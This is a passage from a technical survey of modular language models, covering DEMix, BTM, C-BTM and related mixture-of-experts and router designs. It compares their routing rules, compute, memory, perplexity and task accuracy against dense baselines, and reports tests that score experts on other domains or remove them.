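C-BTM avoids both the sample and the need to run every expert before choosing among them. It converts the text so far into the same kind of tf-idf vector that it used for clustering, and measures the distance from that vector to each cluster centre. The weights are

$$p(D=j \mid x_{<t}) \propto \text{top-}k\left[\exp\left(-\,\mathrm{dist}(h_x, h_j)^2 / T\right)\right]$$

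where $h_x$ is the vector of the text and $h_j$ is the centre of cluster $j$. The values that remain after the top-$k$ step are rescaled to add up to 1. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the rule favours the nearest cluster. If the squared distances to two centres are 1.0 and 1.2, the weights are 0.55 and 0.45 at a temperature of 1, but 0.88 and 0.12 at a temperature of 0.1.

This rule treats each document separately, so it works even if neighbouring documents are unrelated. Its weaknesses are that tf-idf vectors ignore word order and that a short prompt contains few words from which to compute them.

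The temperature mattered a good deal when Gururangan, Li and colleagues varied it for a model with 32 experts trained on 84 billion tokens of web text. A dense model trained on the same amount of text had a perplexity of 13.82.

| Temperature | Top-1 | Top-2 | Top-4 | Top-8 | All 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.55 | 13.16 | 13.05 | 13.00 | 13.01 |
| 0.3 | 13.55 | 13.17 | 13.15 | 13.27 | 13.78 |
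| 1 | 13.55 | 13.30 | 13.49 | 13.89 | 15.04 |

The top-1 results are identical because a single expert gets all the weight at any temperature. At a temperature of 1, using all 32 experts was worse than using one expert or the dense model, because experts from unrelated clusters get enough weight to make the prediction worse. At 0.1, which the researchers used for most of their experiments, unrelated experts get so little weight that including them neither helps nor hurts.

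### Computation, latency and memory

An ensemble of $k$ complete models needs $k$ forward passes per token, so computation grows in proportion to $k$. Latency (the time a user waits) and memory behave differently.

A C-BTM model with 16 experts of 1.3 billion parameters each has 20.8 billion parameters in total. Using all 16 experts takes about 16 times the computation of using one. With top-4, the model uses 5.2 billion parameters per token, a quarter of the total. Latency need not rise, because the experts can run at the same time on different GPUs. Gururangan, Li and colleagues therefore treat the ensemble's latency as that of a single expert, ignoring the small amount of time needed to compute the weights. Users would wait longer if a single GPU ran the experts one after another.

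As in a standard mixture of experts, running only the top four experts doesn't reduce the memory needed. All 20.8 billion parameters have to stay available, which takes about 42 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, compared with 2.6 gigabytes for a single expert.

How the combined model compares with a larger dense model therefore depends on which resource is scarce. The 16-expert model with top-4 reached the same perplexity on web text as a dense model with 6.7 billion parameters. It used less computation per token than the dense model and could respond about as fast as a 1.3-billion-parameter model, but it had three times as many parameters to store as the dense model.

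Switching between complete models also requires extra computation. To avoid repeating work, a transformer normally stores intermediate attention results for the tokens it has already processed, but separate models can't use each other's stored results. An expert that enters the top four halfway through a document must first process everything up to that point. This could happen often in C-BTM, which recalculates its weights at every token. But Gururangan, Li and colleagues found that keeping the weights fixed for the second half of a document didn't reduce performance.

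BTM's weighting rule makes it harder to save computation by using only a few experts, because Bayes' rule requires the likelihood of the text under every expert. Finding the best eight of 64 experts means running all 64 first. A developer can avoid this by picking the experts in advance, for example from the cached prior for a known domain.

### How few experts are enough

A few experts are usually enough, as measured by perplexity. Li and colleagues examined the posterior weights of 64 experts, each with 350 million parameters, on domains that had no expert. For film reviews from IMDB, the expert on film and television reviews had a weight of 0.66. For documents in TeX, a typesetting language, the StackExchange expert had 0.64 and the Markdown expert 0.22. For bills from the US Congress, the weight was spread more widely, with 0.21 for the expert on Supreme Court opinions, 0.13 for the one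 on general web text and 0.11 for the StackExchange expert.

Using only the top eight experts gave almost the same perplexity as using all 64, because most of the other experts' weights were close to zero. Even the top expert alone did better than a dense model trained with the same amount of compute.

C-BTM needed even fewer experts. When its experts were trained on 168 billion tokens in total, using only the top two or four worked about as well as using all of them, and slightly better with 16 clusters of web text. With 128 experts, the top four performed about as well as the full set while using only 3% of the parameters. BAR, another modular design, needs a much larger fraction, with four of its five experts active.

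Gururangan, Li and colleagues ran a harder test by giving their models six text classification tasks, with eight solved examples in each prompt. They averaged accuracy over five random choices of examples. The dense model and the 16 experts, each with 1.3 billion parameters, came from the 168-billion-token training runs on web text.

| Task | Dense model | Top-1 | Top-4 | All 16 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
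| News topics (AG News) | 47.4 | 47.1 | 49.3 | 50.6 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | 61.1 | 62.9 | 62.3 | 62.0 |
| Film review sentiment (SST-2) | 80.2 | 74.3 | 80.0 | 84.0 |
| Amazon review sentiment | 80.7 | 79.1 | 81.3 | 83.2 |
| Financial news sentiment (Phrasebank) | 66.6 | 72.9 | 78.7 | 78.6 |
| Hate speech on Twitter | 60.9 | 56.4 | 61.3 | 61.7 |
| Average | 66.2 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 69.9 |

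Top-1 beat the dense model on only two of the six tasks and had a lower average, although the caption of the researchers' table describes it as usually better. This is disappointing because top-1 is the only setting in the table that uses no more computation than the dense model. Top-4 beat the dense model on five tasks, and using all the experts beat it on all six but took 16 times the computation.

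Much of the problem with top-1 seems to come from which expert it picks. For hate speech on Twitter, the cluster with the highest weight had "data", "software" and "download" as its most typical words, which gives little reason to expect that expert to be good at the task. The researchers also tried choosing experts by their accuracy on the solved examples. They hid the label of one example, used the other seven as the prompt, checked whether each expert got the hidden label right, and repeated this eight times in different orders.

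With this method, top-1 averaged 68.1, above the dense model, and top-4 averaged 69.6. So for some tasks the set contained a better expert than the one chosen using word frequencies. Testing the experts takes labelled examples and requires running all 16, though only once for each task.

### Averaging the experts into one model

With parameter averaging, running the combined model takes only as much compute as running a single expert. Li and colleagues compared several ways of combining eight experts. The figures below are average perplexities on the eight training domains.

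| Method | 125 million parameters per expert | 1.3 billion parameters per expert | Models run per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 19.9 | 14.2 | 1 |
| Average with equal weights | 47.4 | 18.0 | 1 |
| Expert with the highest posterior | 18.0 | 13.8 | 1 |
| Average weighted by the posterior | 18.0 | 13.4 | 1 |
| Output ensemble | 17.2 | 13.0 | 8 |

At the larger size, the posterior-weighted average kept two thirds of the ensemble's advantage over the dense model, at an eighth of the computation. Averaging is less general than this result makes it look, because the researchers estimated the posterior separately for each test domain and so built a different average for each one. The average for court opinions presumably consisted mostly of the legal expert. Of the averages in the table, only the equal-weight one is a single model for all eight domains, and it was much worse than the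 dense model.

Averaging is therefore a good way to make a model that takes little compute to run, for a domain that the developer knows in advance. With 64 experts, the posterior-weighted average was again the best option that took no more compute than running one model, but an ensemble of two experts generally did better.

A fixed average doesn't suit C-BTM, which weights its experts differently depending on the text. Gururangan, Li and colleagues suggested merging the experts anew for each context as future work, and Bertolissi, Hübotter and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *Local Mixtures of Experts*. They start from a general model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, cluster the training text into as many as 1,000 groups, and train a small LoRA adapter for each group.

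When a prompt arrives, the program compares its vector with the centre of each cluster and computes a weight $s_k$ for each adapter. It then drops the adapters with low weights and rescales the rest:

$$w_k = \frac{\max(s_k - \tau,\, 0)}{\sum_i \max(s_i - \tau,\, 0)}$$

Suppose four adapters have weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the threshold $\tau$ is 0.1. Subtracting $\tau$ from each weight eliminates the last adapter, and rescaling the other results to sum to 1 gives weights of about 0.62, 0.31 and 0.08. The program averages the remaining adapters with these weights, adds the result to the general model and generates the whole answer with that one model.

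Choosing ten adapters takes about 5 milliseconds, loading them 30 and merging them 80. The total of 115 milliseconds is about the time the model needs to generate 20 tokens. The loading time is an estimate that assumes a fast connection between the main memory and the GPU. The program does these steps once per prompt, so the delay hardly matters in a long answer, whereas an ensemble of ten adapters takes extra time at every token. Bertolissi and colleagues found that ensembling still gave better predictions than merging.

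Their method also lets a system have far more experts than its GPU can hold. Each adapter takes 172 megabytes, so 1,000 of them would need 172 gigabytes. The researchers keep the adapters in the computer's main memory, which is cheaper, and load only the ones that the current prompt needs. This works because the choice of adapters stays fixed for the whole answer. The researchers tested the merged models on predicting Wikipedia text and Python code, which doesn't show whether the models also do better on tasks.

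### Small models as routers

The weighting rule in BTM takes a lot of compute because the experts themselves calculate the likelihoods. *No Need to Talk* (Filippova, Katharopoulos and colleagues, 2024) keeps Bayes' rule but calculates the likelihoods with very small language models called routers, one per expert, each with 4.4 million parameters. With equal priors, the most probable domain is the one whose router gives the text the highest likelihood. The routers score only the first 256 tokens, and then a single full-size expert processes the entire text.

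Routing takes little computation. Thirty-two routers have 141 million parameters in total, and by a rough calculation, running them all on 256 tokens takes about 2.7% of the computation that a 1.3-billion-parameter expert needs for 1,024 tokens. This agrees with the overhead of under 3% that Filippova and colleagues give for models of that size. For experts with 335 million parameters, the overhead is just under 10%.

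The routers also determine the domains. The researchers first divide some text among the routers at random and train each on its share. They then assign each new text to the router that best predicts its opening, while keeping the shares equal, and repeat the process. Finally, they divide the full training set the same way and train the large experts separately. A developer could presumably use this idea with existing BTM experts by training one small router on each expert's data, but Filippova and colleagues did not test this.

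In a test with four experts of 335 million parameters each, routers with 4.4 million parameters gave practically the same perplexity as routers as large as the experts. Routers can be this small because they only have to recognise what kind of text they are given, which is much easier than predicting the text well.

The routers also work on short texts. With 1.3-billion-parameter experts, the system still beat a dense model of the same size when the routers were given only 32 tokens. The researchers also trained 16 smaller experts using C-BTM's clustering and tf-idf routing, and these had clearly higher perplexity than experts trained and chosen with the small language models. The researchers attribute the difference partly to tf-idf working poorly on short openings.

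These results make top-1 look more promising than C-BTM's classification results do. With 32 experts of 1.3 billion parameters, the system scored 1 to 3 percentage points higher than a dense model on four of five question-answering and reasoning tests, with almost the same computation per token. But the two studies differ in more than their routers, since the 32 experts trained on 2 trillion tokens in total, about 12 times as many as the C-BTM experts.

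Smaller experts can also reach a given quality with less computation. Thirty-two experts with 335 million parameters each reached a perplexity of 9.07, compared with 9.11 for a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters, and needed about a third of the computation to run. The developer has to store about 10.7 billion parameters in total, but since each text uses only one expert, the experts can be on different machines that never exchange data while generating text.

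The main risk is that the router picks the wrong expert at the start, since that expert handles everything after the opening. An ensemble can shift its weights as the text develops. If a question begins with small talk and later turns to tax law, the router may have chosen an expert before the relevant words appeared.

A router can also predict directly which model will answer correctly, as C-BTM did with its solved examples. *ScoutRoute* (2026) describes such a method for independently trained models. A small "scout" model processes the question once. A learned router then uses the scout's internal activations and the confidence of its predictions to estimate each candidate's probability of answering correctly, and only the chosen candidate runs. This avoids testing all the candidates on every question, which would take more compute with each model added.

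### Experts inside one network

Shen and colleagues object that when the domain is unknown, the computation needed to run DEMix grows linearly with the number of experts. This is true of the full Bayesian ensemble, since going from eight experts to 16 doubles the number of likelihoods to compute. The objection is weaker against systems that use a router that needs little computation or a fixed choice of a few experts.

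Their own ModuleFormer avoids the problem because it activates the same number of experts for each token no matter how many a block contains, so extra experts add only a little work for the router. The researchers timed their models on one GPU with 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens and compared them with dense models from the open Pythia and GPT-Neo families, which were trained on the same text collection.

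| Model | Parameters used per token | Latency (milliseconds) | Peak memory (gigabytes) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModuleFormer 4B, top-2 | 350 million | 497 | 27 | 71,017 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 1.4 billion | 918 | 42 | 35,559 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 1.3 billion | 991 | 23 | 32,857 |
| ModuleFormer 4B, top-4 | 700 million | 863 | 27 | 39,931 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2.8 billion | 2,111 | 70 | 15,522 |
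| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 2.7 billion | 1,737 | 35 | 18,788 |

The top-2 model performs about as well as the dense models with 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters, and the top-4 model about as well as those with 2.7 to 2.8 billion. In each group, ModuleFormer has at most about half the latency of the dense models and at least about twice the throughput. The researchers measured throughput, in tokens per second, in a separate test with as many sequences as would fit in the GPU's memory.

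The top-2 model needs less memory than Pythia 1.4B but more than GPT-Neo 1.3B, so Shen and colleagues' claim that their model has a smaller memory footprint depends on the comparison. With 32 long sequences, intermediate results take up much of the memory, which favours a model that does less computation per token. For a single short request, the weights would take up most of the memory, so a model with 4 billion parameters would probably need more than one with 1.3 billion.

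Using the top four experts instead of the top two raised latency by 74%, but peak memory stayed at 27 gigabytes because every expert was already loaded.

Saving memory is harder in these models than in a set of complete models, because the choice of experts can change at every token and in every block. *FlexMoRE*, a later design related to FlexOlmo, reduces memory use by making the experts smaller. A system can also keep only some experts in fast memory and fetch the rest when needed.

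*Cacheable by Design?* (2026) examines how well keeping some experts in fast memory might work, using records of which experts Qwen3-30B-A3B activated on prose, code, mathematics and medical text. This openly available model has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and uses eight per token. An expert active for one token was active for the next 44% of the time, twice as often as chance would predict. In a simulation of one layer processing code, keeping the most recently used 13.4% of experts in fast memory served 65.9% of requests for an expert. Permanently keeping a fixed set of the same size served 59.2%. With perfect knowledge of future requests, fast memory of that size could have served at most 79.1%.

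At a rate of 65.9%, the system still has to fetch nearly three of the eight experts from slower memory for each token in that layer. The paper's attempt to train routers to reuse experts more often had a negative result, so it is not clear that developers can easily improve that rate.

Operators who serve many users can also group similar requests. A server normally processes requests in batches and has to read every expert that any token in the batch needs. *ELDR* (2026) measured the effect of grouping in three jointly trained mixtures. Batches from a single type of task, such as code or medicine, activated 17% to 21% fewer experts at each generation step than mixed batches of the same size. Grouping by language reduced the number by only 3% to 10%. When the experts are complete models and each request is assigned to one of them, grouping is simpler and more effective, because every token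 in a batch can use the same expert.

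## Comparisons with a single model on the same training budget

Dividing a model into experts makes little sense if a single dense model predicts text better after the same amount of training. The papers on DEMix, BTM and C-BTM all test whether it does, but each defines "the same amount" differently.

| Procedure | What is equal | Total parameters, dense and modular | Experts run per token |
|---|---|---|---|
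| DEMix | GPUs and training time, about 48 hours | 1.3 billion and 7 billion | 1 to 8 |
| BTM | Number of updates | 1.3 billion and 10.4 billion | 8 |
| C-BTM with 16 experts | Training tokens | 1.3 billion and 20.8 billion | 1 to 16 |

The modular model always has far more parameters than the single model, from about five times as many in DEMix to 16 times in C-BTM. Gururangan, Li and colleagues deliberately do not match parameter counts, arguing that the total number of parameters has little effect on the computation needed for training. Training a transformer takes an amount of arithmetic roughly proportional to its number of parameters, $N$, times the number of training tokens, $T$. If $k$ experts of the same size each train on $T/k$ tokens, the total is $k \times N \times T/k = NT$, the same as for one dense model. After training, the modular model needs more memory to hold the extra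 parameters and more computation to run several experts per token.

### DEMix: an advantage that shrinks as models grow

The main baseline for DEMix is a dense model that also trains on equal amounts of text from all eight domains. Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues tried a second baseline, a dense model with a special token naming the domain at the start of each block of text. This model gets the same information as DEMix but has no experts. The table shows average perplexity, with a column for each size of the equivalent dense model.

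| Test text and model | 125 million | 350 million | 760 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains: balanced dense | 19.9 | 15.8 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Training domains: dense with domain token | 19.2 | 15.9 | 14.3 | 13.4 |
| Training domains: DEMix, one expert | 18.4 | 15.5 | 14.2 | 13.8 |
| Training domains: DEMix, mixed experts | 17.8 | 14.7 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| Unseen domains: balanced dense | 25.3 | 19.6 | 18.3 | 17.1 |
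| Unseen domains: dense with domain token | 24.8 | 20.4 | 18.4 | 18.0 |
| Unseen domains: DEMix, mixed experts | 21.4 | 18.3 | 17.4 | 17.0 |

At the smallest model size, DEMix with mixed experts had 11% lower perplexity than the balanced dense model on the training domains and 15% lower on unseen ones. At the largest size, these differences shrank to 1.5% and less than 1%. The model with a domain token matched DEMix on the training domains at that size, but was clearly worse on unseen text.

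Mixing experts also takes more computation than running a dense model. When the largest DEMix model used one expert per text, which takes about as much computation as a dense model, it performed slightly worse than the balanced dense model.

At the largest size, using each domain's own expert instead of a dense model trained on the unbalanced corpus lowered perplexity on computer science papers from 13.5 to 12.2 and on product reviews from 14.0 to 12.6. But it raised perplexity on general web text from 13.8 to 14.6 and on news from 12.5 to 13.3. Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues think these two domains benefit from shared training because they overlap with the others.

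The DEMix paper suggests that the average gain shrinks as model size increases because a larger dense model is better at fitting all the domains by itself. The larger experts may also have had too little training. Going by the speeds and batch sizes in the paper, a 48-hour DEMix run processed roughly 160 billion tokens at the smallest size and 110 billion at the largest, and each domain got an eighth of them. That is over 350 tokens for every parameter in a small expert, but only about 17 for every parameter in a large one. If undertraining is the cause, a longer run would restore some of the advantage. The experiment used a single time budget, so it can't distinguish the two explanations.

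### BTM: a steadier advantage

Li and colleagues gave dense, DEMix and BTM models the same number of updates at each size. The table shows average perplexity over 16 domains, eight with their own experts and eight without. The last column is a control in which the experts trained on random portions of the text.

| Parameters per expert | Dense | DEMix | BTM | Experts trained on random text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
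| 125 million | 22.5 | 20.8 | 19.8 | 24.7 |
| 350 million | 18.5 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 21.5 |
| 750 million | 17.0 | 15.6 | 15.0 | 19.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 16.3 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 18.9 |

BTM had 10% to 12% lower perplexity than the dense model at every size. This is unlikely to be chance, at least for the smallest models, which Li and colleagues trained with eight different random seeds. The standard deviation of the average perplexity across seeds was 0.14 for the dense model, 0.05 for BTM and 0.63 for DEMix. DEMix's leads of 0.1 and 0.2 at the largest size in the earlier study could therefore easily be noise, unless larger models vary much less.

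Part of BTM's steady lead may come from a weaker baseline. The balanced dense models in the BTM and DEMix studies have the same design and train on the same eight domains. At 125 million parameters, both have a perplexity of 19.9 on those domains. At 1.3 billion, the dense model in the BTM study has a perplexity of 14.2 on those domains and 18.4 on unseen ones, compared with 13.6 and 17.1 for the one in the DEMix study. BTM itself has 13.0 and 16.3, so its perplexity would still be 4% to 5% lower than the stronger baseline's.

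Comparing BTM with a single model at equal numbers of updates slightly understates BTM's advantage, because its updates take less GPU time. At the largest size, separated experts complete updates 33% faster than the single model, so a run that makes half its updates after the split takes about 12% less GPU time.

Counting updates also leaves out the computation needed to run the ensemble, which is eight times that of the dense model unless the developer averages the experts' weights into one model for a known domain.

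### Experts trained on random text

BTM combines eight models, which together have eight times as many parameters as the dense model. This could lower perplexity even if no expert specialised. To test this, Li and colleagues pooled the text from all eight domains, divided it at random into eight parts and otherwise followed the BTM procedure, including the seed phase.

The random experts have the same total size as the BTM experts and take the same compute to run. But at 1.3 billion parameters per expert, their average perplexity was 18.9, well above the dense model's 16.3. Even domain experts with no seed phase did better, at 15.6.

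The likely reason is how much relevant text each expert gets. Suppose 80 billion tokens remain after the seed phase, 10 billion from each domain. A dense model trains on all of them, including the 10 billion tokens of law. The legal expert trains on the same 10 billion tokens of law, so it misses only what the other domains could have taught it. An expert trained on a random eighth of the text also gets 10 billion tokens, but only about 1.25 billion of them are law. Splitting the text randomly therefore produces eight similar general models, each with much less training than the dense one. Li and colleagues suspect that such models make the same mistakes, in which case averaging their predictions corrects few of those mistakes.

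This control rules out extra parameters and averaging as sufficient explanations, and it is also evidence against an explanation based on batch size. Each expert trains on an eighth of the GPUs, so its updates use smaller batches of text, which can make training more efficient for a given number of tokens. The random experts used the same small batches and still did badly.

Averaging helps once the experts differ. On the training domains at the largest size, the best single expert accounts for about a third of the ensemble's advantage over the dense model, and combining experts accounts for the rest.

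In their C-BTM paper, Gururangan, Li and colleagues also found that experts trained on random groups of documents did worse than the dense model.

### C-BTM with more text

C-BTM's dense baseline is the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, trained further on as many tokens as all the experts combined. After 84 billion tokens of web text, the baseline's perplexity was 13.82, compared with 13.50 for two experts, 13.22 for eight and 13.00 for 32 at the best settings.

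The experts' lead over the dense model widened as the amount of text increased, up to the largest budget of 168 billion tokens, on both web text and academic papers. However, the way the researchers increased the budget may have put the dense model at a disadvantage. Every run had 10,000 updates, so more text meant larger batches. At the largest budget, the dense model processed about 16.8 million tokens per update and each of 16 experts processed about 1 million, but they all used the same learning rate. Very large batches often bring diminishing returns. Gururangan, Li and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of training on more text might give different results. The poor results with random groups suggest that batch size is not the whole explanation, since those experts also trained with small batches.

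The researchers repeated the experiment with 6.7 billion parameters per expert and budgets of up to about 21 billion tokens. Using several clusters was still better than using one, but by less. They attribute this to the much greater computation used to train the larger OPT model before they split it.

### Sixteen small experts against one larger model

C-BTM's 16 small experts, with four active at a time, matched the perplexity of a 6.7-billion-parameter dense model on web text and used 3.5 times less training computation. This figure includes the original training of both OPT models.

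The factor of 3.5 is an estimate, because the two models did not reach exactly the same perplexity at any measured point. The researchers interpolated between measurements to find how much computation each would need to reach a given perplexity. They note that the factor depends on how much training each OPT model had at the start. Neither starting model had trained on this web collection. The experts then had 168 billion tokens of further training on web text, while the larger dense model in the task comparison had 20 billion. Some of the small experts' success is therefore probably due to their extra training on the kind of text in the test.

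On the six classification tasks, average accuracy was 69.0% for the larger dense model, 68.8% for C-BTM with four of the small experts active and 69.9% with all 16. Gururangan, Li and colleagues describe the performance as comparable, but this depends heavily on the Twitter hate speech task, where the larger dense model scored 37.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Without that task, its average is 75.3%, compared with 70.3% for four experts and 71.7% for all 16. Much of the remaining difference comes from classifying news topics, where the larger model scored 68.1% and neither version of C-BTM scored much above 50%.

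### The unstable mixture of experts

A standard mixture of experts is a more natural comparison than a small dense model, because a developer who can store 20.8 billion parameters could also train such a mixture. Gururangan, Li and colleagues built one by "upcycling" OPT. They copied the feedforward network in every other block 32 times, added a router and continued training on the same web text, with two experts active per token.

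This mixture did better than C-BTM at small budgets. As the budget grew, it fell behind C-BTM and then behind the dense model, and at still larger budgets its loss consistently diverged. Versions with 64 or 128 experts had the same problem. The highest peak learning rate that avoided divergence was a tenth of the rate for the dense model and the C-BTM experts.

The researchers suggest that changing the training text after OPT's original training may have caused the instability. They conclude that C-BTM substantially outperforms mixtures of experts, but that is too broad because their baseline failed to train properly. The experiment mostly shows that upcycling this model with these settings did not work. Shi and colleagues later ran a more useful test, comparing FlexOlmo with a jointly trained mixture.

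### Larger comparisons by other researchers

Suchin Gururangan, Mike Lewis, Noah Smith and Luke Zettlemoyer co-wrote all three papers, so results from other groups are especially valuable. The two larger comparisons below come from researchers at Apple and their collaborators, and have several authors in common. They use related methods instead of repeating the BTM experiments.

Filippova and colleagues used a single expert for each text, which removed one of the main weaknesses of the earlier comparisons, the extra computation needed to run an ensemble. Their dense baseline was the same size as one expert and was trained on the same total number of tokens. With 1.3-billion-parameter experts, perplexity was up to almost 18% lower than the baseline's, for less than 1% more training computation. With 335-million-parameter experts, it was up to nearly 14% lower. The experts beat the dense model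 on every segment of text that the routers assigned, so the gain did not come from only a few of them.

The gain grew with the number of experts, but so did the amount of training text. The runs with 4, 16 and 32 of the larger experts used 266 billion, 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens, or a little over 60 billion per expert. In the largest run, the dense baseline had about 1,500 training tokens per parameter. A model that small probably gains little from more text, so a developer with that budget might prefer to train a larger dense model.

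Task scores improved by at most 3 percentage points, a smaller gain than in perplexity. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the experts matched or beat the dense model in 42 of 56 subjects.

Seto and colleagues compared their split models, which also use just one of their 16 experts for each text, with larger dense models. They set the training budget at the computation needed to train a 6.7-billion-parameter dense model on about 140 billion tokens, which is enough to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model on about 720 billion tokens. They measured average accuracy on eight question-answering and reasoning tests.

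At both 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, the split models scored 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than dense models of the same size. The 1.3-billion-parameter experts scored lower than the 6.7-billion-parameter dense model, but the 2.7-billion-parameter experts scored 0.6 points higher. These larger experts use roughly 40% of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's computation per token, though all 16 together have about 43 billion parameters to store. On five specialised kinds of text, including legal documents and scientific papers, the 1.3-billion-parameter experts improved perplexity by an average of 9.3% over a dense model of the same size trained on the same budget.

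Storing fewer experts reduces the benefit only slightly if the developer knows the tasks in advance. In a smaller run, Seto and colleagues kept only the experts for the two clusters most relevant to each test, seven experts in all. After 120 billion tokens of shared training, average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 61.0%. When they chose the experts using only MMLU's training questions, average accuracy was 59.6%.

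In these experiments, a single dense model did best at small training budgets. Above a certain budget, split models of the same size were always better, and that threshold was higher for larger models. With a fixed budget, the advantage of splitting should therefore shrink as the models grow, as it did with DEMix. This makes undertraining a more plausible cause of DEMix's shrinking gain, although DEMix, unlike the split models, shares its attention layers.

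Seto and colleagues also report that a dense model would need up to 50 times as much text to match the split models at large budgets. That figure needs care because it compares models of a fixed size. When a small dense model is close to the best loss it can reach, even a slight improvement takes an enormous amount of text, and training a larger model is usually better. In most of their tests across sizes, split models were competitive with or better than a larger dense model trained with the same computation. A single dense model did best only at budgets where the best size moved from 350 million to 760 million parameters.

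The largest experts in these two newer studies have 2.7 billion parameters, and most of the task tests are multiple choice. It remains unclear whether the advantage extends to much larger models, or to writing code and following instructions. Morrison and colleagues test those two abilities by comparing BAR with retraining a single model.

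## Scoring experts on other domains and switching them off

In the BTM and C-BTM comparisons, experts trained on random portions of the text did worse than a dense model, so the gains seem to depend on how the experts differ. Researchers can test those differences by scoring each expert on text from every other expert's domain. They can also remove an expert and measure how much worse the model gets at that expert's domain.

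### Every expert on every domain

Eight experts and eight domains give 64 perplexities, which are hard to compare because some domains are easier to predict than others. Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues therefore divide each one by the perplexity of the domain's own expert:

$$R_{ij} = \frac{\text{perplexity of expert } i \text{ on domain } j}{\text{perplexity of expert } j \text{ on domain } j}$$

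In a table with a row for each expert and a column for each domain, each entry is the expert's perplexity on that domain divided by the perplexity of the domain's own expert, so the diagonal is 1. If every other number in a column is above 1, the domain's own expert is the best of the eight. Each row shows how well one expert transfers to other domains. For example, the legal expert in the largest DEMix model has a perplexity of 6.7 on court opinions. Another expert with a perplexity of 13.4 on the same text would have a ratio of 2, meaning that it typically gave the correct next token half as much probability as the legal expert did.

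In that model, each expert is best on its own domain. The medical and newswire experts do much worse on most other domains. The experts for general web text and news articles transfer much better, probably because their training text covers many subjects, including some law, medicine and products. The newswire expert also covers news, but it was trained on separate sentences, which may be why it transfers badly.

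The researchers found that experts transfer better between domains that share more two-word sequences, with a correlation of 0.40. This fairly weak relationship accounts for about 16% of the variation. The test statistic they report is consistent with a calculation over all 64 domain pairs, including each domain paired with itself, which would make the correlation look stronger than it is between different domains.

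Gururangan, Li and colleagues found the same pattern when an algorithm chose the domains. They ran all 32 experts from a C-BTM model on held-out documents from each cluster of web text, and each expert was best on its own cluster. Two experts whose clusters had typical words such as "just", "like" and "love" did reasonably well on other clusters, while the experts for the "site, page, website" and "app, phone, video" clusters did poorly on all the others. The "site, page, website" cluster may contain a lot of standard website text that is little help in modeling ordinary prose, even though "site" and "page" sound general.

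The gaps between more recent experts vary widely. In *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models*, Fanì and Ersoy (2026) trained four experts from a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters. They score an expert on a domain by dividing the perplexity of the domain's own expert by the tested expert's perplexity and multiplying by 100, so a score of 50 means the tested expert has twice the perplexity.

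| Expert | Mathematics | Biology | Law | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 100 | 91.4 | 41.6 | 91.1 |
| Biology | 71.2 | 100 | 31.6 | 69.9 |
| Law | 71.0 | 86.4 | 100 | 89.5 |
| Dialogue | 66.4 | 88.0 | 33.2 | 100 |

The biology expert has more than three times the legal expert's perplexity on legal text, but the legal expert has only about 16% higher perplexity than the biology expert on biology. Training on law evidently helps greatly on legal text and does fairly little harm elsewhere. In a set of smaller models, the history and philosophy experts scored 98.6 and 97.0 on each other's domains. Each is still best on its own domain, but by a negligible margin.

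An expert can also be the best at a task even when its extra training helped little. Shi and colleagues scored seven standalone experts on a range of tasks. The creative writing expert scored 67.5 at writing poems, compared with 47.8 for the public model it started from. The news expert scored 77.7 at writing news, but the public model scored 76.0. On tests of understanding scientific papers, the academic expert scored 52.0 and the educational text expert scored 51.7.

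### Text that fits several experts

The domain posterior also indicates how distinct the domains are, since it is higher for experts that predict a text well. Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues found that the matching expert had the highest posterior for each training domain, though it was not always close to 100%. For Reddit comments, it was estimated at about 80%.

Domains without an expert gave more mixed results. Papers on language processing went mostly to the computer science expert, as expected. Restaurant reviews were divided among the experts on product reviews, web text and Reddit. But commercial contracts went mainly to the web-text expert, even though the model had a legal expert. The legal expert had trained on court opinions, which apparently don't read much like contracts. A domain's name can therefore be a poor guide to which expert will be useful.

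The matching expert, used alone, did worse than a dense model on Reddit comments, web text and news. The table gives perplexities for the largest models.

| Domain | Dense model | Matching expert only | Mixed experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | 13.8 | 14.6 | 14.3 |
| News articles | 12.5 | 13.3 | 13.1 |
| Reddit comments | 28.4 | 30.6 | 28.1 |

These are also the domains whose experts transfer relatively well, and the same overlap probably explains both results. Mixing the experts makes up for some of the loss, but it brings perplexity below the dense model's only on Reddit.

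The amount of data may also be part of the reason. This dense model trained on the unbalanced corpus, about a third Reddit comments and a fifth news articles, whereas DEMix gives each domain an eighth of its training. Web text is stronger evidence for the effect of overlap, because the dense model still did better on it even though it makes up only about 9% of the corpus.

### Removing an expert from DEMix

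If an expert holds most of what a model has learned about a domain, removing that expert should leave a model much like one that never trained on the domain. Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues tested this in their smallest DEMix model, which has 125 million parameters per GPU. They switched off each expert in turn and measured the perplexity of a mixture of the other seven on that expert's domain. For comparison, they retrained the model from scratch without that domain's data.

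The last column below gives the increase in perplexity after removing the expert, as a percentage of the difference in perplexity between the full model and the one retrained without the domain. A value of 100% would mean that removing the expert raised perplexity as much as never training on the domain.

| Domain | All experts | Expert removed | Never trained on the domain | Share of the difference |
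|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newswire sentences | 13.7 | 25.5 | 30.4 | 71% |
| Computer science papers | 15.7 | 22.4 | 25.4 | 69% |
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 87% |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 | 65% |
| General web text | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 | 142% |
| News articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 | 128% |
| Reddit comments | 34.4 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 79% |
| Product reviews | 20.5 | 39.0 | 43.0 | 82% |
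| Average | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 | 83% |

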